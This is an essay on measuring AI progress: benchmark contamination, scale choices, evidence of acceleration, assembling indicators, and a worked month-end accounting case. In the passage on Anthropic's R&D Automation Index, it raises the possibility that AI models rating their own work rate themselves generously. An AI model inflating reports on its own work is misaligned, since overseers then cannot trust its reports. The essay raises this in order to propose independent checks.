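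The most direct check is to write fresh questions in the same style and see whether scores on them rise as much. Suppose an old model scores 60% on the public questions and 58% on fresh ones, while a new model scores 80% and 66%. The gain is 20 points on the public questions but only 8 on the fresh ones, so up to 12 points of the public gain may come from preparation for the test. With 200 questions in each set, however, the standard error of that 12-point difference is about 6.6 points if all four scores are independent. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error, but 30 fresh questions would still be too few to show much.

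Fresh questions may also be harder by accident, but testing a second model helps to check for this. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grew from less than 1 point to about 25 on Mercor's new BrowseComp tasks. If the two models differed in only one general ability, equal scores on the old tasks would predict roughly equal scores on the new ones, however hard those were. Extra difficulty alone is therefore a poor explanation for the wider gap. Either DeepSeek's model had gained more from training on the public tasks, or the new tasks depend on a skill at which Claude is better, but the comparison doesn't show which.

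Private test sets stop developers from training on the exact questions, but developers can still buy thousands of similar ones and train on those. Testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers, so they also have to trust the developer not to keep them.

That makes **neighbouring tasks** valuable. These need the same skill in a form that developers have little reason to prepare for, such as bugs in a company's private code for a bug-fixing benchmark. If the gain disappears on these tasks, it was probably specific to the test. If it only shrinks, the tasks may just be harder, so it helps to run an older model on them too.

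### How much a point is worth

A real gain can look large or small depending on where it falls on the scale. The table uses the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 0.15 and an assumed gain of 10 points every year in the best model's ability.

| Year | Ability | Score on a test of difficulty 150 | Score on a test of difficulty 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 18% | 0.2% |
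| 2 | 150 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 160 | 82% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 170 | 95% | 18% |
| 5 | 180 | 99% | 50% |

Progress would appear to stall after the third year if we looked only at the easier test, and to start suddenly after two years of almost none if we looked only at the harder one.

The Remote Labor Index is still near the bottom of its S-curve. In log-odds, which turn the S-curve into a straight line, the score rose by about 0.7 from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and by about the same amount from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. In points, the gains were 4.2 and 7.5, which makes progress seem to have sped up. The harness also improved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, according to Epoch AI's release dates, so the second gain mostly reflects the difference between two models of about the same age, one of which costs more to run.

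The same gain in capability also raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI calculates that moving from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI's puzzles but about 35 on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. If models gain 14 index points a year, that rise takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

Writers on an online forum have argued that nobody can fully correct for these distortions, because general ability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that 10 index points are the same improvement at 130 as at 150. The index calculates the distances between models by assuming that the same curve relates ability to score on every benchmark, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the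 models.

Time horizons at least have a familiar unit, but twice the hours need not mean twice the ability. METR's estimate rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to hours, that one upgrade would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, the rise is 1.3 doublings, which sounds more plausible, but this means that whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the choice of scale.

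These arguments are strong against claims such as "twice as capable", but both measures still have many uses. Stretching the scale in any way doesn't change the order of the models or the date on which a model first completes a particular job. Both measures also allow comparisons over more years than a single benchmark can cover. And a scale without natural units can still predict well, as the index did for METR's time horizons.

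Expressing a gap in months also avoids the problem. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a question at length before answering, came out in September 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, has an index value of 136.6. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, came out in February 2025 with about the same value (137.6, with overlapping margins of error). It was therefore about five months behind o1-mini, and stretching the scale would not change that.

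### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Many people believe that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and the Epoch Capabilities Index provides much of the evidence. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, scores rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

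The apparent acceleration is unlikely to be due to chance. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra flexibility. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Because there are only 17 data points, this is good but not overwhelming evidence. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, and it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend.

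Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On three of four measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests), the results favoured an acceleration over one steady line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The broad result held when the researchers adjusted for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

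METR's doubling times also suggest a speed-up. The table gives the number of days in which the 50% time horizon doubled.

| Models released since | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old values for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster for recent models on both suites, so the change of tasks didn't create the acceleration, though it did affect the size of the acceleration. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year with a doubling time of 109 days, and about 17-fold with one of 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The correction METR made to its curves in March 2026 matters less. From January 2024 to November 2025, an 89-day doubling time gives nearly eight doublings. Cutting the last horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling,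 which lengthens the doubling time to about 92 days.

Reasoning models use more computing power for each question, and developers were also increasing that amount during this period. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from this extra computing power. Users still get better answers, but a fair comparison should include what those answers cost.

Training aimed at the tests is harder to rule out. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setup, which makes WeirdML a good neighbouring task, and it showed no acceleration. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate speed-up could have occurred without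 being detectable. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The most awkward objection, from the forum critics, is that the scale could make steady progress look like an acceleration. One of them estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of the new benchmarks also test multi-step reasoning, which suits the new models. METR's suite changes in a similar way where very short tasks give way to longer ones, and the best models reached that point at about the same time. Both measures could therefore be misleading in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The index gives each benchmark its own slope, which should allow for differences in sharpness, but only if all the benchmarks follow the same curve. A better test would run old and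 new models on one unchanged set of tasks, with plenty at every level of difficulty.

Scores in mathematics and programming rose faster after reasoning models appeared than the earlier trend would have predicted. If the index had kept rising at 8.3 points a year from April 2024, the best model at the end of 2025 would have scored about 142. OpenAI's o1 reached that score in December 2024, so the leading models were about a year ahead of the old trend. The factor of 1.85 describes the index, not the growth of ability in general. This evidence also doesn't show that AI's usefulness at paid work began growing faster in 2024, because GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all appeared after the change.

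The index also shows no sign that progress was still speeding up by mid-2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI likewise describes the growth since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use reasoning.

In the newer assessment mentioned in the previous section, which covers only Anthropic, METR estimates that progress there has about doubled, according to Globaia. The benchmark evidence for this uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so the public index could have missed the change. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders will be able to test whether they score above the trend of about 14 points a year.

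## Assembling a set of indicators

The choice of indicators should start from the decision they will inform, not from the tests that happen to exist. For example, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled matters to a government deciding how soon to regulate AI, but hardly at all to a company deciding whether to replace a retiring bookkeeper. Burnham follows this order in Epoch AI's list of nine big questions. He first asks questions such as whether AI can do a whole job or carry out AI research, and then looks for benchmarks that would help answer them.

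### The selection procedure

1. Write down the question and the decision it serves, including who will decide and by when. "Is AI getting better at finance?" serves no decision. "Should we replace the two accountants who retire next summer?" does.
2. Choose at least one indicator for each link from ability to effect. A system has to be able to do the work, do it consistently, do it under real conditions, and save time or money overall.
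3. Score the candidates from 0 to 2 on the seven criteria in the table below.
4. Fix baselines and thresholds before collecting any results.
5. Write down what each pattern of results would mean, especially the patterns in which the indicators disagree.
6. Set a rule for replacing tests that saturate.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Would a change in this number change the decision? | The tasks leave out the hardest part of the work |
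| Room to rise | How far is the best system below the highest achievable score? | The leading systems are within each other's margin of error |
| Grader quality | How often would people who use this kind of work agree with the grader? | Nobody has checked |
| Independence | Who pays the measurer, and who can withhold results? | The developer does both |
| Repeatability | Could someone else get the same number for the same system? | The harness is secret or keeps changing |
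| Cost | What does each update cost, including people's time? | Nobody can afford to test the next model |
| Lead time | How long before the effect does the number move? | It moves after the decision is due |

It is better to drop any candidate that scores 0 for relevance or grader quality, and use the other criteria to choose among the rest, than to add up the scores. If the scores were added up, a cheap, independent and repeatable test of irrelevant work could beat an expensive test of relevant work.

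Relevance needs the most care because the same kind of indicator can have very different values on different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of only about 4. Ho cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. If both ratios held for one model, its horizon would differ by a factor of at least 800 between the two kinds of task.

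The choice of baseline can matter just as much. METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving 1.9 times as fast as before depends on a comparison with earlier growth, which METR warned may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If analysts choose a baseline after seeing the results, they can pick one that supports almost any view.

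A set of indicators needs a rule for replacing tests because models can saturate them quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. A sensible rule is to start looking for a harder test when the best score reaches 70%, and to run at least three models on both tests before dropping the old one. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.15, going from 70% to 95% takes 14 index points, or about a year at the recent pace. On a steeper test such as ARC-AGI, it takes under nine months.

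### Existing sets and what they are for

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three indicators to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. The update defines this as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The indicators are the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives the company's programmers, and the leading developer's revenue.

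Time horizons are easier to measure than the speed-up, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers. The group gives the speed-up the most weight because it has a clearer idea of how large a speed-up an Automated Coder would provide.

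Its simplest model assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. If today's speed-up is *u*, the target is *U* and each doubling takes *d* months, then

months to wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which together imply reaching the target in 21 months, or about May 2028. The target may be clearer than it is for time horizons, but the current speed-up is much harder to pin down. He treats 1.04, a figure from METR's second trial of programmers, as something like a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey in April gave 4. Reaching the target would take 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

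All three indicators gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his values for the speed-up.

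The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has built a set of indicators for a different purpose. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in beta in June 2025 after five years of work by more than 50 experts, compare AI with humans on nine scales. Two scales cover communication (language and social interaction), and four cover thinking (solving problems, being creative, judging ideas and one's own reasoning critically, and learning and remembering). Three cover the physical world (vision, handling objects and robotics). Each scale has five levels, which the OECD describes by what AI systems can do accurately and consistently, so an isolated success doesn't count.

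The OECD chose this approach because benchmark scores mean little to non-experts, and even researchers can't tell how the scores relate to real tasks. It wants the indicators to inform policy, for instance on what schools should teach. The OECD also gives social interaction its own scale, although few benchmarks test it.

A later OECD technical report explains how the team built the scales and responded to peer review, and proposes a method for estimating how AI will affect the demand for skills. It also contains a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the beta version left out.

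Each scale has only five levels, so a system can improve a lot without reaching the next one. The OECD also admits that good benchmarks for the advanced levels often don't exist yet. The indicators therefore suit a ministry planning a curriculum for the next decade much better than a company choosing between current models.

The Forecasting Research Institute tracks expert opinion. It asks the same kinds of questions of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

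Forecasting questions like these make people commit to a definition and a way of settling the answer, and asking them repeatedly shows how opinion changes. But the answers measure forecasters' beliefs about AI rather than its abilities, so they can lag behind the technology if the forecasters haven't kept up with it.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a single activity at a single company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate its AI research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work was at AL5.

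Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models might rate themselves generously, and if a newer model rated the later records, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by having one version of the model rate the records from both months and having outsiders rate a random sample. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

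Even a perfectly accurate rating wouldn't show how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also speeds up some of the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger, but the index doesn't measure that.

### An index, a list of milestones or a dashboard

A single index is best for comparing many models and for noticing a change of pace. It also leaves less room for picking whichever test best supports a claim. But an average can hide the one number that matters for a decision. The AI Futures Project once calculated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure that mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI was at only 17% of its predicted level,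 while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the prediction.

Milestones suit decisions that need a trigger, because an event such as "an agent has closed the accounts of ten subsidiaries without a correction" either has happened or hasn't. They work only if the wording is exact. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions, would have been better. Without intermediate predictions, nobody can tell that a forecast is going wrong until its deadline.

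A dashboard shows several indicators side by side without combining them. It is the best choice when greater ability might not produce the expected effect, because it can show a rising test score next to flat output. The *AI Index*, which Stanford University publishes every year, is a very large example. In the technical chapter of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that the top four companies' models were rated within 25 points of one another in public voting. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. A reader who saw only the ranking might think the leader was clearly better.

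The more indicators a dashboard has, the more likely it is that at least one will give a false alarm. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Four to six indicators are enough for most decisions, each with a milestone as its threshold. One of the indicators can be an index.

### Testing AI on your own work

The most relevant test for an organisation is usually its own work, and a rough version is cheap. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying AI agents on each of three tasks from Epoch AI, which published his results in February 2026. By contrast, he estimates that the professionals' time alone for GDPval's 1,320 tasks would have cost about $700,000.

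Ho counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result in practice. He also forecast when an agent would first succeed.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | It worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but he would rather have rewritten it from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
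| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text reached one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The article was still full of small errors after about 40 comments. Ho finds writing articles easier than building such a website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn writing. People's sense of what is difficult is therefore a poor basis for choosing which tasks to test.

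The forecasts have dates and probabilities, so they can be checked. If they are right and the tasks are independent, there is a 23% chance of at least one success by the end of 2026 and a 2% chance of two or more. Two successes would suggest that Ho was too pessimistic, though a single improvement, such as better control of a web browser, could help with more than one task.

Ho doesn't think success on all three tasks would put him out of work. If AI took over preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A private test should therefore get new tasks whenever the work changes.

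Epoch AI published the trial partly to encourage lawyers, economists and others to try the same thing. Its weakness is that one person chose the tasks, ran the agents, judged the results and made the forecasts. Six changes would make such a test less subjective:

- Draw at least 20 tasks at random from a log of past work, so that nobody can pick the ones that suit their expectations.
- Write the acceptance rule first, including how many minutes of correction are allowed.
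- Mix in colleagues' work without labels, and have two people judge everything separately.
- Give every agent the same time, budget, tools and number of comments.
- Keep the old outputs and have the judges grade some of them again alongside the new ones. People's standards may rise as they get used to better AI.
- Use tasks whose answers aren't online. The code for Ho's website task was mostly private, but his article was already published, and he could only tell the model not to look at it.

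### A worked case: month-end accounts

Suppose a company with 40 subsidiaries prepares accounts for each one at the end of every month. Two of its accountants retire next summer, and the finance director must decide by March whether to replace them. The decision depends on when AI agents will be able to prepare the accounts with only a final human check.

The company picks 40 past files at random. Each contains what the accountant had at the time, such as bank statements, invoices and emails, but none of the later corrections. The controller, who signs the accounts, accepts a file if she would sign it after checking it for no more than 30 minutes. In the first test, she accepts 22 of the agent's 40 files. The company sets the threshold at 36 accepted files, because its remaining accountants would have time to redo about four files each month before the reporting deadline.

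Some months later, a new model reaches 36. For an observed rate *p* on *n* files, the Wilson method, which works better than the simple standard error for small samples and high scores, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 40, this is (0.948 ± 0.105)/1.096, or roughly 77% to 96%. The interval for the original 22 files is 40% to 69%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. It is much less clear that the agent is good enough. At a true rate of 77%, the controller would reject about nine files a month, and the staff could redo only four. Even at a true rate of 90%, she would reject more than four in 37% of months.

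Reaching 36 should therefore prompt a live trial, but it should not settle the staffing decision. The company adds a public test, a repeated-run measure and a field measure, and writes down the thresholds for all four measures at the start.

| Indicator | What it is for | Baseline | Threshold | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the harder *JobBench* tasks | Early notice of better models | 46% | 60% | Rerun the private test |
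| Private test on 40 past files | Whether the work is acceptable here | 22 accepted | 36 accepted | Start a live trial if the repeated runs also pass |
| Five runs on each file | Consistency | 12 files correct every time | 34 files correct every time | Start a live trial if the private test also passes |
| Staff hours per file in a three-month live trial | Effect on the company's work | 9 hours | 3 hours, with no rise in later corrections | Leave both jobs unfilled |

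*JobBench* is a reasonable public test because its tasks involve conflicting documents, as month-end accounts often do, and the best score in May 2026 left plenty of room for improvement. For the repeated runs, a program compares the closing balances with those in the final, corrected accounts, so the controller doesn't have to read 200 files. The live trial covers a random half of the subsidiaries, and the hours counted include checking and rework.

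The company should also test the controller's final check. It could plant ten known errors, such as an invoice entered twice, and count how many she finds in her 30 minutes. If she finds only six, her signature is weak evidence that the accounts are right, no matter who prepared them.

Three patterns of results would lead to different decisions:

**The public score rises to 65%, but the controller still accepts only 23 files.** The improvement hasn't carried over to this company's work. The rejected files may show why. If most of them break a rule that the accountants know but never wrote down, it would be worth writing down the rules and repeating the test. Until the result improves, the company should advertise both jobs.

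**The controller accepts 37 files, but only 20 are right in all five runs.** The agent can prepare most of the accounts, but not reliably. The company could run it twice on each file and send the file to an accountant if the balances differ, although this would miss mistakes that both runs share. The company should measure how many files that leaves for people, and in the meantime replace at least one accountant.

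**Both tests pass, but the live trial cuts staff time only from nine hours to seven.** Something other than the agent's ability is now holding up the work. Subsidiaries may be sending their invoices late, or the controller may be redoing calculations because she doesn't trust the results. A better model would probably not help much, so the company should find out how staff spend the seven hours before it leaves any job unfilled.

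### How sets of indicators go wrong

People choose indicators after seeing the result. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, published three months earlier, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by then at less than 4%. Because the forecast was already public, nobody could pretend afterwards to have expected the result.

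*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then used several further methods, including extrapolations of AI's research judgment, employees' reported productivity and Anthropic's automation levels. Most predicted that AI would outperform the best human research teams at some point between early 2027 and mid-2028. It was reasonable to revise the forecast quickly after such a surprise. But the group chose these methods after reading METR's report, so the agreement between the methods can't count as a successful prediction. Their forecasts will be better evidence if the methods correctly predict results in 2027.

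**Several indicators measure the same thing.** Many of those extrapolations also depend on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so one error in that data could affect them all. If *k* indicators have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the error variance to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of a single indicator's. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging five indicators reduces it only to 76%, about as much as averaging 1.3 independent indicators would. Adding a sixth coding benchmark is therefore much less useful than adding one measure of finished work.

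In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, without any model getting better. He may have had good reasons, and the group explains its changes openly. Anyone who changes a threshold should also explain the change openly and keep reporting the result under the old one.

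People can disagree about whether a vague threshold has been crossed even if nobody changes it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had apparently already crossed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

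**Interested parties do the measuring.** Even outside evaluators may be only partly independent. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also controlled the access and had the right to redact. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators still depend on companies' permission, unlike bank examiners.

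An interested party sometimes reports a less flattering or dramatic figure than others do. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for its acceleration before METR estimated 1.9. The estimates differed because METR used data on unreleased models. It is still worth asking what the measurer would gain from each possible result.

In the month-end example, the company selling the agent would gain from a high score, so it shouldn't choose the files or judge them. The controller has an interest too, since the accountants whose jobs are in question work for her. Her company could ask its outside auditors to judge ten of the files without knowing who prepared them, and compare their decisions with hers.
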